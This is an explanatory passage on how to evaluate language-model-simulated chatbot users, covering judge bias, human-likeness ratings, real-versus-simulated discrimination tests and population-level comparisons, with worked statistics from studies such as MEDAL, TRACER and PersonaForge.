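The easiest check is to run the judge on messages from real people. A tester could take conversations from WildChat, give the judge each user message with the conversation before it, and count rejections separately for each type of message, such as complaints, repeated questions, and very short or misspelt messages. If the judge rejects 10% of ordinary requests but 50% of complaints, it is biased against complaints. The tester should separately count messages that break a deliberate rule, such as the one against greetings. This check requires no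 new conversations, but it can't show how the user model reacts to a rejection.

For that, the tester would have to generate conversations from the same seeds, with the same user model and chatbots, in three versions:

| Version | What happens to a draft |
|---|---|
| No judge | The first draft always enters the conversation |
| Judge without reasons | The user model replaces a rejected draft but doesn't learn why it failed |
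| Full loop | The user model also receives the rejected draft and the judge's reason |

If complaints become rarer as soon as the judge is present, the judge is selecting against them. If they become rarer only in the full loop, the judge's reasons are steering the user model towards agreement. The tester should compare all three versions with real conversations, because a user model may complain too much to begin with, and the loop would then make it more realistic. Running the version without a judge adds relatively few calls, only a quarter as many as the full loop needs by Mendonça and colleagues' estimate.

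A language model would probably have to label the complaints in so many conversations, and its bias could distort the result. To guard against this, *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) uses the same model to label both simulated and real customers, then repeats the labelling with a model from another family. Using one labeller cancels its errors only if they are equally common on both sides. A labeller that recognises polite complaints but misses rude ones would undercount real people's complaints, so human annotators should check a sample of the labels from every version.

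Human annotators should also compare rejected drafts with their replacements. Unlike Gholami and colleagues' annotators, they should choose the message that a real person is more likely to have sent and be able to declare a tie. Estimating a preference to within 5 percentage points takes about 385 pairs, since 1.96² × 0.5² / 0.05² ≈ 384. A tester who wants to know which of the judge's criteria to keep needs that many pairs for each kind of fault. The criteria for role reversal and the wrong language will probably pass such a test, but those for brevity and repetition are less likely to. A tester who has to choose criteria before running the test could have the judge record brevity and repetition without rejecting the message for them.

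## Asking people to rate the synthetic turns

Model judges can rate fluent simulated users higher than real people, so researchers also ask human annotators how human the user's messages sound. Annotators typically read a conversation and score the user's side from 1 to 5. These human-likeness ratings are cheap to collect, but they depend heavily on which conversations the annotators see and what they compare them with.

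### MEDAL's ratings

For MEDAL, Mendonça and colleagues had annotators rate the simulated users in 600 conversations, 100 in each language. All ten annotators were from the researchers' institution and had a background in linguistics or computational linguistics. Chinese, English, French and Portuguese had two annotators each, while German and Spanish had one each. When two annotators rated the same conversation, the team counted the lower score. Even so, 79.3% of the conversations got a 5 and 18.7% got a 4. About 11 of the 600 scored below 4, and none got a 1.

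These 600 conversations weren't a random sample of MEDAL's output. GPT-4.1 had already removed the 6.44% in which it detected role reversal or the wrong language, so the annotators never saw what were probably the worst simulated users. The team also chose the 600 to test dialogue evaluators, so they wanted many kinds of chatbot fault. In each language, they started with one conversation for every pairing of a user model and a chatbot, using only those in which GPT-4.1 had found no fault. They then added conversations with various faults until they had 100, balancing the overall scores and the chatbots as far as possible.

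Removing the worst users probably raised the ratings, but not by much. If all the removed conversations would have scored below 4, and the 600 were otherwise typical, the share of conversations with a 4 or 5 would have been

0.98 × (1 − 0.0644) ≈ 92%.

The effect of selecting faulty chatbots is harder to predict. A confusing chatbot may draw odd replies from the simulated user or make the simulated user seem more human by comparison.

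The annotators also looked for eight kinds of chatbot fault in the same conversations and gave the chatbot an overall score. Mendonça and colleagues estimated that the work would take each person about four hours. If that covers both tasks, annotators had about 2.4 minutes to read each conversation and answer ten questions. That is long enough to notice a user who starts giving advice, but subtler habits, such as always agreeing with the chatbot, are easy to miss.

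### High scores with low agreement

Krippendorff's alpha for these ratings averaged 0.259, which Mendonça and colleagues call slight agreement. The figure can only come from the four languages with two annotators. Alpha depends on how much the scores vary, so it can be low even when the scores are uniformly high, as they are here.

Suppose that two annotators rate 100 conversations. Both give a 5 to 82 of them and both give a 4 to another 4. On the remaining 14, one annotator gives a 5 and the other a 4. They agree on 86% of the conversations. Alpha compares their disagreement with the amount expected by chance:

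α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed rate of disagreement, here 0.14. Dₑ is the probability that two scores drawn at random from all 200 would differ. There are 178 fives and 22 fours, so

Dₑ = 2 × 178 × 22 / (200 × 199) ≈ 0.197

α ≈ 1 − 0.14 / 0.197 ≈ 0.29.

Nearly all the scores are fives, so two random scores would match about 80% of the time. The observed agreement of 86% is only slightly better. The alpha here is the nominal version, which treats all differences between scores as equally serious. Versions for ordered scales give the same result because the annotators used only two scores.

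The same rate of agreement would give a much higher alpha if the scores were more varied. If both annotators had given a 5 to 43 conversations and a 4 to another 43, and still disagreed on 14, alpha would be 0.72. When one score dominates, changing a few ratings can also change alpha a lot. In the original example, both annotators gave a 4 to four conversations. If they had both given a 5 to two of those instead, alpha would have dropped from 0.29 to 0.15, with agreement still at 86%.

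This happened in MEDAL. When the two French annotators marked whether the chatbot repeated itself, they agreed on 97% of the conversations, yet alpha was only 0.39. These figures would result if both annotators marked one conversation as repetitive, disagreed about three, and left the other 96 unmarked.

MEDAL's low alpha therefore means that the annotators often disagreed about which users were slightly less convincing. It doesn't cast doubt on the finding that they thought most of the users were convincing. A single rating of 4 is weak evidence that a conversation is worse than one rated 5, so these ratings are a poor guide to which conversations a developer should fix. If we treat 0.259 as the reliability of one person's rating, the Spearman–Brown formula implies that reaching a reliability of 0.8 would take about 12 annotators per conversation. Far fewer annotators are enough to estimate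 the average over hundreds of conversations.

High agreement wouldn't prove that the annotators read carefully either. Two people who gave every conversation a 5 without reading it would agree perfectly, and alpha would be undefined because Dₑ would be 0. A tester can rule this out by including some conversations with obvious faults, such as those that GPT-4.1 removed for role reversal, and checking that they score lower.

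### Design choices that change the score

An annotator who rates single messages can't notice faults that develop over several turns, such as a user who keeps starting with "That's true". An annotator who rates whole conversations can notice them, but has to cover all the user's messages with one score. If one message in ten sounds artificial, 41% of conversations with five user turns contain at least one such message, and annotators may still give most of those conversations a 4. MEDAL's annotators gave one score per conversation, so the results don't show how many turns were weak.

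The wording of the question matters because a message can be typical of real users without sounding natural. Someone who types "weather lisbon tmrw" is using a chatbot like a search engine, as many people do, but an annotator may find the message mechanical and rate it lower. A developer who uses such ratings to choose a user model may pick one that never writes this way. Asking how likely it is that a real person sent the message to a chatbot is safer. The scale also needs enough range to show improvement. When 79% of conversations already get the highest score, a better simulator can barely raise the average.

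Mendonça and colleagues preferred specialists partly because earlier researchers had found that few crowdworkers passed the training for this kind of annotation. Linguists are well placed to notice unidiomatic French, but ten people from one institution may not judge as the wider public would. Groups can differ measurably in their ratings. In *COMPANIONSIM*, Anthis, Díaz and Shelby (2026) studied how people see chatbots that act like companions, for example by expressing emotions or validating the user. Women, older people and those who seldom use AI found such chatbots less humanlike than other participants did. Judgments of simulated users may vary in the same way.

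With a fixed budget, a tester can collect several ratings per conversation, which gives a better estimate of each conversation's score, or rate more conversations, which gives a better estimate of the average. Neither corrects for an annotator's bias if one person supplies all the ratings. MEDAL had no second annotator in German or Spanish, so a lenient annotator would have raised the scores for all 100 conversations without being detected.

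Taking the lowest score is stricter than taking the mean, and it becomes stricter with every added annotator. If each annotator independently scores 2% of conversations below 4, the lowest score will be below 4 in about 4% of conversations with two annotators and almost 10% with five, even though the simulated users are the same. Lowest scores are therefore not comparable between studies with different numbers of annotators, or even between MEDAL's German and French results. The mean doesn't have this problem, but it can hide an occasional very low rating, so a study should also report how often each score occurred.

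Annotators should also not know which users are simulated, because knowing may make them look for faults or excuse them. Hiding the labels achieves little if every user in the study is simulated, since annotators may soon work this out. They can then judge each conversation only against their own idea of how people write or against the other simulated conversations. Including real users makes hiding the labels useful and provides a baseline.

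### Which side the annotators rated

Reports of human ratings are easy to misread when a language model wrote both sides of a conversation. In *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025) had people rate the two sides separately. The study, led by researchers at Google DeepMind, measured how often chatbots behave as if they were human, such as by claiming feelings or a body. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro played the users. One simulated user says they feel completely burnt out, remembers childhood as an easier time and asks what the chatbot enjoyed most as a kid.

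To check that these users were believable, the team had three crowdworkers rate each side of 290 conversations. They used four questions from the Godspeed questionnaire, an established survey of how humanlike something seems. The simulated users averaged 4.46 out of 5 and the chatbots 3.47. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that their simulated user appeared convincingly human.

People saw the two sides very differently, rating them a full point apart. Gemini 1.5 Pro was also one of the four chatbots in the study, so the gap can't be due entirely to an ability that only the user model had. But it is easy to seem more human than a chatbot, which answers a tired person with advice and may point out that it had no childhood, while the simulated user talks freely about its own. The simulated user can therefore seem far more human than the chatbot and still be less convincing than a real person.

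Chen and colleagues evaluated TurnFlow in more detail. Three annotators rated 40 simulated conversations, drawn from all five of TurnFlow's challenge types, and flagged individual turns that had particular faults.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Naturalness of turns | 4.4 out of 5 |
| Coherence of the conversation | 4.6 out of 5 |
| Consistency with persona and style | 4.4 out of 5 |
| Flag: too complete | 4.1% of turns |
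| Flag: too polite | 2.5% of turns |
| Flag: sounds like a template | 5.8% of turns |

TurnFlow's conversations average about nine exchanges, so the last figure comes to roughly one template-like message in two conversations. These flags are more useful to a developer than the averages, because each flag identifies a specific fault in a specific message. But the flags need a baseline too, because some real people are very polite and others write their whole request in the first message.

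A separate check shows that how natural a simulated user sounds reveals little about whether it does what the test requires. Chen and colleagues compared three ways of controlling the user in 40 scenarios and manually judged whether each conversation still tested what it was supposed to. The user had to reveal the important facts, avoid solving the problem itself and ask the final question at the right point.

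| How the user was controlled | Conversations that passed |
|---|---|
| The user model sees the whole scenario and decides what to reveal | 3 of 40 |
| A fixed plan sets what the user does in each turn | 14 of 40 |
| TurnFlow's full method, which also reacts to the chatbot | 35 of 40 |

In one scenario, the user wants a communication plan for a week with an important call at 4:30 pm on a day they leave the office at 4:15. With the fixed plan, the user asked for the schedule but never mentioned leaving early, so the chatbot couldn't have noticed the conflict. An annotator who hadn't read the scenario would have no reason to find this user unnatural. The naturalness ratings covered only the full method, so they can't show whether the extra control made the users sound more or less human.

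*CoReflect* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) also reports a human study, with 40 cases and three annotators. In its method, a planner writes instructions for each of the simulated user's turns, and after each round an analyser revises the criteria for judging chatbots. The annotators rated conversations from three successive rounds, using the same criteria as the model judge, so that the researchers could check whether the revisions brought the judge's ratings closer to people's. The criteria concern how well the chatbot completes the task and adapts to the user, so the ratings don't measure whether the simulated user sounded human. Li and colleagues assessed the simulated user in a separate, small study.

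CompanionSim is much larger, and its participants rated real conversations as well as simulated ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote both sides of 2,240 conversations. For each side, it received separate instructions and three messages from existing datasets as examples of style. In the first study, 628 people in the United States gave each conversation an average of 4.1 ratings. In the second, 3,646 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, India and Nigeria gave each an average of 15.8.

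Anthis and colleagues asked participants to rate the chatbot's naturalness, likability, human-likeness and two kinds of trust, so a high naturalness score could come from smooth chatbot replies even if the user's messages were stilted. The second study found that companion-like behaviour made chatbots seem less humanlike, an effect the first had not found. The extra ratings may have helped to reveal it, but the participants also came from more countries.

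| Study | Conversations | Side rated | Annotators per conversation | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mendonça and colleagues | 600 | Simulated user | 1 or 2 | None |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 290 | Both, separately | 3 | Chatbots in the same conversations |
| Chen and colleagues | 40 | Mainly the simulated user | 3 | None |
| Li and colleagues | From 40 persona–scenario pairs, in three rounds | Chatbot | 3 | Model judge |
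| Anthis and colleagues | 2,240, plus real ones | Chatbot | 4.1, then 15.8 on average | Real conversations |

### When simulated users seem more natural than real ones

TurnFlow's score of 4.4 for naturalness is hard to interpret because the annotators didn't rate real users on the same scale. They might have given real users 4.9, which would make the simulated ones noticeably less convincing, or 3.9, which would mean the simulated ones come across as more natural than people. Chen and colleagues say that their ratings don't show whether the simulator reproduces the full range of real users' behaviour. The same uncertainty applies to MEDAL's 98% and the DeepMind study's 4.46.

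A score above that of real users is a success for some purposes. CompanionSim was designed to show how people react to different chatbot behaviours. It reused the same opening messages for each behaviour, and the simulated users had to be plausible enough not to distract from the chatbot. Anthis and colleagues accept that their simulated conversations may not match the distribution of real ones, but a mismatch would do little harm to a comparison between behaviours.

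The same result is a reason for caution if the aim is to predict how a chatbot will cope with real users, because scoring half a point above them is as much of an error as scoring half a point below. Annotators can only rate simulated users higher if they notice some difference between simulated and real users. Real people misspell words, leave out context and change the subject, and annotators may mark them down for it. A chatbot tested with simulated users who do this less gets messages that are easier to understand than the ones real users will send.

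In Wang and colleagues' test of single replies, people mistook the generated reply for the real one slightly more than half the time. Conversations can also seem more natural while being less realistic. Zhou, Su and colleagues studied conversations produced by a single writer, which people found more natural even though the characters agreed too easily.

Comparing simulated conversations with old chat logs can exaggerate how natural the simulated user is. The logs may contain replies from weaker chatbots, and an annotator who finds the chatbot clumsy may give the whole conversation a low rating. The simulated conversations would then seem more natural because the chatbot is newer, not because the simulated user is better.

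Finding no significant difference between the ratings of real and synthetic users' turns doesn't by itself show that they are equivalent, since a small study can easily miss a difference. To show equivalence, a tester has to decide in advance how large a difference would matter, then check that the confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within that margin.

### A minimum design

The number of conversations depends on the margin and on how much the ratings vary. Suppose a tester would accept a difference of up to δ = 0.25 points on a five-point scale, and that ratings vary as much as those of the DeepMind study's simulated users, with a standard deviation of σ = 0.87. For an 80% chance of showing equivalence when there is truly no difference, using a 90% confidence interval, each group needs

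n = 2σ² × (1.645 + 1.282)² / δ² ≈ 208 conversations.

The formula assumes independent ratings and counts one per conversation. Collecting three ratings for each provides some reserve, which is useful because annotators differ in strictness. A workable study would then look like this:

1. Draw 210 real conversations at random, in the relevant language and preferably with the chatbot that the simulated users will test. If there are no suitable logs, recruit people to use the chatbot for something they actually need. People who are given MEDAL's scenes would be acting too, so they would provide a baseline for role-play rather than for real use.
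2. Write a seed context from each real conversation and generate one simulated conversation from it with the same chatbot. Include every result that the simulator would normally deliver, and report how many conversations its filters removed.
3. Add 30 conversations with obvious role reversal, to check that the annotators notice it.
4. Remove all labels and shuffle the conversations. Give each of 15 annotators 42 real conversations, 42 simulated ones and 6 with role reversal, so that three people rate every conversation. Tell them that some of the users are simulated, but not how many.
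5. Ask how likely it is that a real person wrote the user's messages, from 1 to 5, and tell the annotators to ignore the quality of the chatbot's replies. Have them flag any user turn that seems overly polite, overly complete or template-like.
6. Report the mean difference with its confidence interval, the share of each score and the rate of each flag, for real and simulated users separately. Report raw agreement next to alpha.

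Each annotator rates 90 conversations. At two minutes per conversation, this takes three hours, or 45 hours for all 15 annotators. At the $20 an hour that Dou and colleagues paid their crowdworkers, the ratings would cost $900, not counting the cost of the real conversations. A simulator for several languages needs a separate study in each language, with annotators who speak it well.

Every annotator sees equal numbers of simulated and real users, so a strict or lenient annotator affects both averages alike. Comparing against real turns also makes the flags easier to interpret. If annotators call 6% of simulated turns template-like, but also 5% of real ones, the developer has little to fix.

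The tester should first check the ratings for the conversations with role reversal. If they don't score clearly lower than the real ones, the annotators have missed an obvious fault, and their other ratings can't be trusted. If they score lower but the real and simulated users both average close to 5, the scale may be too coarse to show a remaining difference. The tester can then show annotators a real and a simulated user side by side and ask which is which.

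## Asking people to tell simulated users from real ones

In a discrimination test, annotators make a judgment that can be marked right or wrong. They either see a real and a simulated conversation side by side and say which is which, or see a single conversation and decide whether a person or a language model wrote the user's messages.

### What chance looks like

In the side-by-side form, an annotator who guesses is right half the time, because every pair contains exactly one simulated user. If the simulated user is obvious in a share s of the pairs and annotators guess on the rest, they will be right on s + (1 − s)/2 of the pairs. Under these assumptions, a score of 60% means that the simulated user was obvious in about one pair in five.

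With single conversations, the percentage of correct answers depends on the mix. If only a quarter of the users are real, an annotator who always answers "bot" is right 75% of the time without reading anything. It is safer to compare how often annotators call real users human with how often they say the same of simulated users. If they can't tell the difference, the two rates are equal. When half of the conversations are real, the share of correct answers is

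0.5 + (h − f)/2,

where h is the rate for real users and f the rate for simulated ones. A score of 60% then means a gap of 20 percentage points.

Annotators notice differences between simulated and real conversations more easily when they see them side by side. In the standard model from signal detection theory, a difference that lets annotators get 60% of single conversations right lets them get 64% of pairs right. Showing one conversation at a time is easier to set up, though, because each simulated conversation doesn't need to be matched with a real one on the same subject.

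Some tests also allow "not sure", which changes the chance level. An annotator who can't tell the difference, answers "not sure" for a fifth of the pairs and guesses on the rest will be right on only 40% of all pairs. Counting each "not sure" as half a correct answer brings this back to 50%.

### Early comparisons with role-players

In *LLM Roleplay*, Tamoyan, Schuff and Gurevych (2024) ran a side-by-side test with models that are now several generations old. They gave 20 people ten goals to pursue with a Llama 2 chatbot, such as working out how much feed 20 chickens need for their last meal of the day. Four language models then played users with the same backgrounds and goals. Another 20 people each judged 40 pairs of conversations, one with a real user and one with a simulated user, and correctly identified the simulated one in 66.25% of the 800 pairs. The rate was highest for Vicuna, at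 77.5%, and lowest for Mixtral, at 56%.

Tamoyan and colleagues take a 50% detection rate to mean that simulated users are indistinguishable from real ones, but their annotators could also answer "not sure". Every pair in their results is either detected or undetected, so they presumably counted "not sure" as undetected. If so, guessing would have produced a detection rate below 50%, and Mixtral's rate was further from chance than it appears. Length could also have been a clue, since conversations with GPT-4 as the user averaged 7.6 exchanges, compared with 2.6 for Llama 2.

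Chalamalasetti, Hakimov and Schlangen (2025), in *clem*, asked a single annotator which of two booking conversations was more natural. One was from MultiWOZ, a collection in which people acted out written goals, and in the other a language model played a user with the same goal. The annotator preferred the simulated conversation in 19 of 50 pairs when Qwen2.5 32B played the user, but in only 8 of 50 when Llama 3.3 70B did. GPT-4o, rating the conversations one at a time, had given the two models similar naturalness scores, 4.65 and 4.42 out of 5.

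If annotators are asked which conversation is more natural, they could recognise every simulated user and still choose the simulated conversation half the time, so a score of 50% wouldn't show that simulated users are indistinguishable from real ones. In MultiWOZ, people played the booking system as well as the user, so the annotators may also have been reacting to the system's replies.

### What gives simulated users away

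*TRACER* sampled 500 real sessions in which customers wrote to a business's automated agent on a mobile app. It paired each with a simulated session based on the same customer profile and asked annotators to pick the human. Annotators were right more than 98% of the time when general-purpose models such as Gemini 3.1 Pro played the customer, and 61.8% of the time when a small model trained on real sessions did so. Their accuracy dropped to 49.5% after the small model was trained further with a reward for making the simulated customer's interest rise and fall as it had in a real session.

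The annotators also chose from a list of reasons why a user seemed artificial, and could tick more than one.

| Reason | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | Trained on real sessions | Full TRACER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No typos, fillers or other imperfections | 96.6% | 98.8% | 12.2% | 3.0% |
| Sentences too tidy | 43.4% | 50.6% | 29.6% | 17.0% |
| Too much information at once | 87.2% | 78.2% | 2.6% | 0.8% |
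| Too cooperative | 81.0% | 85.8% | 30.4% | 27.2% |
| Mechanical replies | 8.0% | 82.4% | 13.8% | 4.4% |
| Out of character | 38.4% | 46.2% | 9.6% | 1.4% |
| Abrupt change of emotion | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

After training on real sessions, far fewer simulated messages were overloaded or lacked the imperfections of real ones. The extra training barely reduced excess cooperation. It may be easier for a model to learn how customers write than to learn when they refuse to go along with something. But there are no matching figures for real customers, some of whom are also very cooperative, so a rate of 27.2% may be close to normal.

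Abrupt changes of emotion hardly affected the annotators' judgments, although their guide told them to look for these. The models may still have handled emotion poorly, because a simulated customer who stays calm and agreeable throughout gives annotators no changes of emotion to judge.

The guide probably influenced the other figures too. It listed typos and words like "um" as signs of a person, and all-in-one answers and heavy politeness as signs of a language model. Annotators without such a list might have noticed other things, or given the same verdicts without being able to say why.

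Some of these signs also affect how the chatbot performs. *VISTA* (Lu, Shea and colleagues, 2026) describes two simulated customers trying to return an item. When the shop's chatbot asked for an order number, one gave only the number. The chatbot failed to find the order and didn't ask for anything else that would identify the account. The other customer had clicked through the account pages first and volunteered extra details, and the chatbot completed the return. Those details hid a fault that a person who said less would have run into.

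### Verdicts on single conversations

Lu and colleagues also tested single conversations, using a chatbot that helps students with problems such as rescheduling an exam. Four graduate students judged 75 conversations with real customers and 75 from each of three simulators. One simulator looked up information through software tools, one had to navigate the website, and a hybrid could do both. The judges read only the user's messages and answered "human", "bot" or "unsure". Hiding the chatbot's replies kept them from influencing the judges, but made it hard to notice when a user ignored what the chatbot had said.

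The annotators mistook the hybrid for a person 6.3% more often than the website simulator and 18.7% more often than the simulator with tools. If these are percentage points and all four annotators judged every conversation, each difference has a margin of error of up to 8 points, so the hybrid's lead over the website simulator could be chance. These differences also only rank the simulators against each other, and a tester would have to compare the hybrid with the real customers to find out whether it passes for a person.

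*PersonaForge* (Lv, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared real users with simulated users who bring work tasks to an AI agent. It used 16 real sessions, 16 from the full simulator and 16 from each of two weakened versions. One weakened version lacked parts of the description that guides the simulated user. The other drew a persona first and invented a request to suit it, whereas the full simulator works backwards from a real request. To remove superficial clues, the study matched the number of user turns and normalised the formatting.

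| Source of the conversation | Judged human |
|---|---|
| Real users | 75% |
| Full simulator | 72% |
| Shortened description | 66% |
| Persona drawn first | 62% |

Lv and colleagues report that annotators were right 51.6% of the time and conclude that they couldn't reliably distinguish the simulated users from real ones. The percentages fit two annotators who each judged every conversation, giving 32 verdicts on real users and 32 on each version of the simulator. The annotators would have been right in 24 of the verdicts on real users and 9 of those on the full simulator, which is 33 of 64, or 51.6%. That figure therefore seems to leave out the weakened versions of the simulator. With those included, only 56 of 128 verdicts were correct, or 44%. The annotators called real users human more often than any version of the simulator, but their accuracy was low because they leaned towards "human"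 when three quarters of the conversations were simulated.

A 95% confidence interval for 33 correct verdicts out of 64 is

0.516 ± 1.96 × √(0.516 × 0.484 / 64) = 0.516 ± 0.122,

or about 39% to 64%. The result is compatible with annotators who noticed nothing. It is also compatible with annotators who were right 64% of the time, which would mean calling real users human 28 percentage points more often than simulated ones.

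The reported p-value of 0.90 doesn't establish whether annotators can tell simulated users from real ones. It means that annotators who were only guessing would score at least this far from 50% in 90% of such studies, not that there is a 90% chance of no difference. If annotators could identify users with 60% accuracy, a study with 64 verdicts would reach statistical significance only about 30% of the time.

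The results for the weakened versions have the same problem. The largest gap, between 75% and 62%, comes from four verdicts and has a margin of error of about 22 points. Lv and colleagues take the lower rates as evidence that the missing components make simulated users seem more real, but that evidence is weak. On this sample, the test can't reliably separate real users even from a simulator deliberately made worse.

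The two annotators also agreed on which users were human no more often than chance would predict, with a Fleiss' kappa of −0.04 (like Krippendorff's alpha, kappa is 0 at chance level). Lv and colleagues infer that the conversations contained no clue that both annotators recognised, but careless annotators would produce the same result.

### Showing that people can't tell

As with human-likeness ratings, a tester who wants to show equivalence has to set a limit in advance, here a detection rate, and collect enough verdicts to rule it out. Suppose the limit is 60% and annotators are in fact guessing. For an 80% chance of ruling out 60%, with a one-sided test at the 5% level, the tester needs

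n = [(1.645 × √(0.6 × 0.4) + 0.842 × √(0.5 × 0.5)) / 0.1]² ≈ 151 verdicts.

The simulator passes if at most 80 of the 151 verdicts are correct. A score well below 50% would also reveal a difference, because annotators who consistently mistake simulated users for real ones are responding to something that distinguishes them. Ruling out both 60% and 40% takes about 210 verdicts. Lowering the upper limit from 60% to 55%, with no lower limit, raises the number of verdicts needed from 151 to about 615.

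These numbers are correct only if the verdicts are independent, but one annotator's verdicts tend to resemble each other. If each annotator gives m verdicts with a correlation of ρ between them, the tester needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many verdicts. With 10 verdicts per annotator and a correlation of 0.05, the 151 verdicts become about 219. Recruiting more annotators is therefore better than giving a few of them long lists.

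TRACER's result is much stronger evidence than PersonaForge's, although both are close to 50%. If the 500 verdicts are independent, the interval around 49.5% runs from about 45% to 54%. If each of the ten annotators gave 50 verdicts with a correlation of 0.05, the upper end rises only to 58%. The same team of annotators had caught the general-purpose models almost every time, so they could recognise a simulated user. But TRACER had trained on 8,040 sessions from the same app, so the result doesn't show that it could pass for a customer elsewhere.

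### Why the results differ

| Study | Form | Real side | Annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamoyan and colleagues | Side by side | People given set goals | 20, with varied experience |
| Chalamalasetti and colleagues | Side by side, "more natural" | People given set goals | 1 |
| Lu and colleagues | Single conversation | Real customers | 4 graduate students |
| Lv and colleagues | Single conversation | Real users | Probably 2 |
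| *TRACER* | Side by side | Real customers | 10, trained |

Annotators identified the 2024 models in about two thirds of pairs, but they identified much newer general-purpose models in nearly all of TRACER's pairs. Differences between the tests could easily explain this gap, and it is unlikely that models became so much worse at playing a user.

One likely reason is that the real users were also playing a part, since they had to ask about imaginary chickens. They had the whole problem in front of them, could copy its wording and had little reason to get impatient. A language model working from the same text will probably write something similar. A customer with a problem of their own may forget a detail or leave halfway through, so a simulated user who does neither is easier to spot.

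The annotators also differed in skill. Some of those in LLM Roleplay had never used a chatbot, whereas TRACER's had about a year of data-labelling experience and a detailed guide. Trained annotators are harder to fool. The kind of conversation probably matters too, because customers often send fragments, so a polished paragraph looks more unusual from them than in a detailed request to an AI agent.

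Matching length and formatting, as Lv and colleagues did, stops annotators from relying on superficial clues and is appropriate for testing whether the wording sounds human. But a simulated user that goes on too long or writes in neat lists will also do so when it is used to test a chatbot. Testers should therefore leave these differences in when checking whether the simulator behaves like a user.

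A side-by-side test of MEDAL would need new seeds based on real conversations, since the existing seeds have no real counterpart. MEDAL's rules also forbid the simulated user from opening with a greeting, so annotators could soon learn that any user who opens with "hi" is a person. Excluding real users who open with a greeting would make the comparison fairer, but the test would then not measure how well MEDAL represents them.

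## Comparing simulated conversations with real ones as a set

Suppose that 15% of real users complain at some point, and that simulated users write exactly like them except that they never complain, as with the shop's polite simulator. In a side-by-side test, even annotators who know that only real people complain will have to guess whenever the real conversation contains no complaint, so they will be right on just 0.15 + 0.85/2 = 57.5% of the pairs.

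The missing complaints are much easier to notice in a whole set than in a single conversation. If simulated users complained as often as real ones, in 15% of conversations, a set of 20 would contain no complaints about 4% of the time (0.85²⁰), and a set of 100 would contain none about one time in 11 million. A population comparison checks many behaviours at once for differences like this.

### Measuring the difference

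Most population comparisons follow roughly the same procedure:

1. Collect real conversations between people and a chatbot.
2. Have a language model summarise what each person wanted, without describing how they behaved.
3. Give each summary to the user model and let the simulated user pursue the same task with a chatbot.
4. Label the real and the simulated conversations with the same categories and the same labeller.
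5. Compare how often each label occurs in the two sets.

Using the same tasks for simulated and real users matters because people complain more about some tasks than others. Simulated users with easier tasks might complain less than real users even if they behaved exactly like people.

A simple measure for the last step is the total variation distance. If P(c) is the share of real conversations in category c and Q(c) the share of simulated ones, the distance is

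TV = ½ Σ |P(c) − Q(c)|.

It is 0 if the two sets have identical shares and 1 if they have no category in common. In the example, there are two categories, with and without a complaint:

TV = ½ (|0.15 − 0| + |0.85 − 1|) = 0.15.

So 15% of the simulated conversations would have to change category to match the real ones. Some distance also arises by chance. Two random sets of 100 real conversations, drawn from a population in which 15% contain a complaint, would differ by about 0.04 on average. A tester should therefore also measure the distance between two sets of real conversations, and treat it as the lowest a simulator can be expected to reach.

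### Predicting one person's next message

Earlier researchers often compared simulated messages with real ones one at a time. In *Real or Robotic?*, Ivey, Kumar and colleagues (2024) gave nine language models the first message and the chatbot's reply from each of 2,000 English WildChat conversations. The models had to write what the person would say next or indicate that the person would leave. Twelve people wrote 50 prompts for this task, and the 46 that produced usable output yielded 828,000 simulated replies. The researchers compared these with the real replies on 21 measures, such as length, politeness, parts of speech and typing errors.

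The simulated replies matched the real ones poorly, but the task is also hard for people. Another 12 people wrote 1,273 replies to the same conversations and did no better than the models on vocabulary, meaning and style. They did better on syntax and on predicting when the user would leave, which the models predicted less accurately than a coin toss. Depending on the model, the simulated users carried on in 87.1% to 98.6% of conversations. The choice of prompt affected the results more than the choice of model, at least among these models, which are now several generations old.

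In a further analysis of 100,000 conversations, simulators most closely matched people who wrote like a language model, with long, polite messages and few typing errors. Stories were easier for them to continue than conversations about programming.

Even people can't predict a stranger's next message well, so a simulator shouldn't have to. Most of the measures Ivey and colleagues used also have a drawback for judging a set of users, because they are correlations across conversations and ignore differences in overall level. If every simulated message were three times as long as the real one, the correlation for length would be perfect. Comparing the two sets of conversations would show the extra length. It would also allow for replies that differ from the real ones but are typical of users in general.

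### Which gaps a persona closes

Liu and colleagues, who had criticised evaluations that check only whether scores agree, built a framework called realsim to compare the conversations themselves. They selected about 1,000 English dialogues from WildChat and LMSYS-1M, another public collection of chatbot conversations. In each dialogue, the user spent at least four turns on a single task. The dialogues cover 16 domains, including travel, finance, nutrition and mental health. GPT-4o-mini summarised each task in fewer than 20 words, and simulated users then worked on the same task with a GPT-4o-mini chatbot.

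The framework has eight dimensions. Two describe what users do in the conversation: their intent, such as finding information or having a text written, and the feedback they give. Three describe the user's emotion, identity (what people reveal about themselves) and knowledge. The other three are length, linguistic complexity and language errors.

Liu and colleagues tested UserLM-8b and three prompted models, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.2 and Gemma 3. They gave each prompted model a generic persona ("a human user") and, separately, an informed one written for the task, such as an adult newly diagnosed with type 2 diabetes, which made seven simulators in total. The table shows each simulator's distance from the real users. For the prompted models, the first number is for the generic persona and the second is for the informed one.

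| Dimension | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5.2 | Gemma 3 | UserLM-8b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | 28.3 → 29.6 | 14.7 → 14.9 | 23.8 → 23.2 | 9.9 |
| Feedback | 45.4 → 45.3 | 27.5 → 27.3 | 27.6 → 25.4 | 6.7 |
| Emotion | 18.8 → 18.7 | 5.2 → 2.1 | 11.9 → 10.3 | 3.0 |
| Identity | 49.6 → 77.7 | 58.0 → 91.5 | 57.9 → 89.0 | 22.7 |
| User turns | 0.91 → 0.70 | 1.98 → 1.23 | 2.69 → 1.78 | 1.52 |
| Words per conversation | 268 → 373 | 510 → 1,951 | 209 → 288 | 60 |

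The first four rows are total variation distances, multiplied by 100. The last two are Wasserstein distances, which measure how far values have to shift on average to turn one distribution into the other. This distance can be above zero even when the two averages are the same. Conversations simulated by GPT-4o-mini with the generic persona averaged 7.01 user turns, as did the real ones, but the Wasserstein distance between them was 0.91 turns because their lengths were spread differently.

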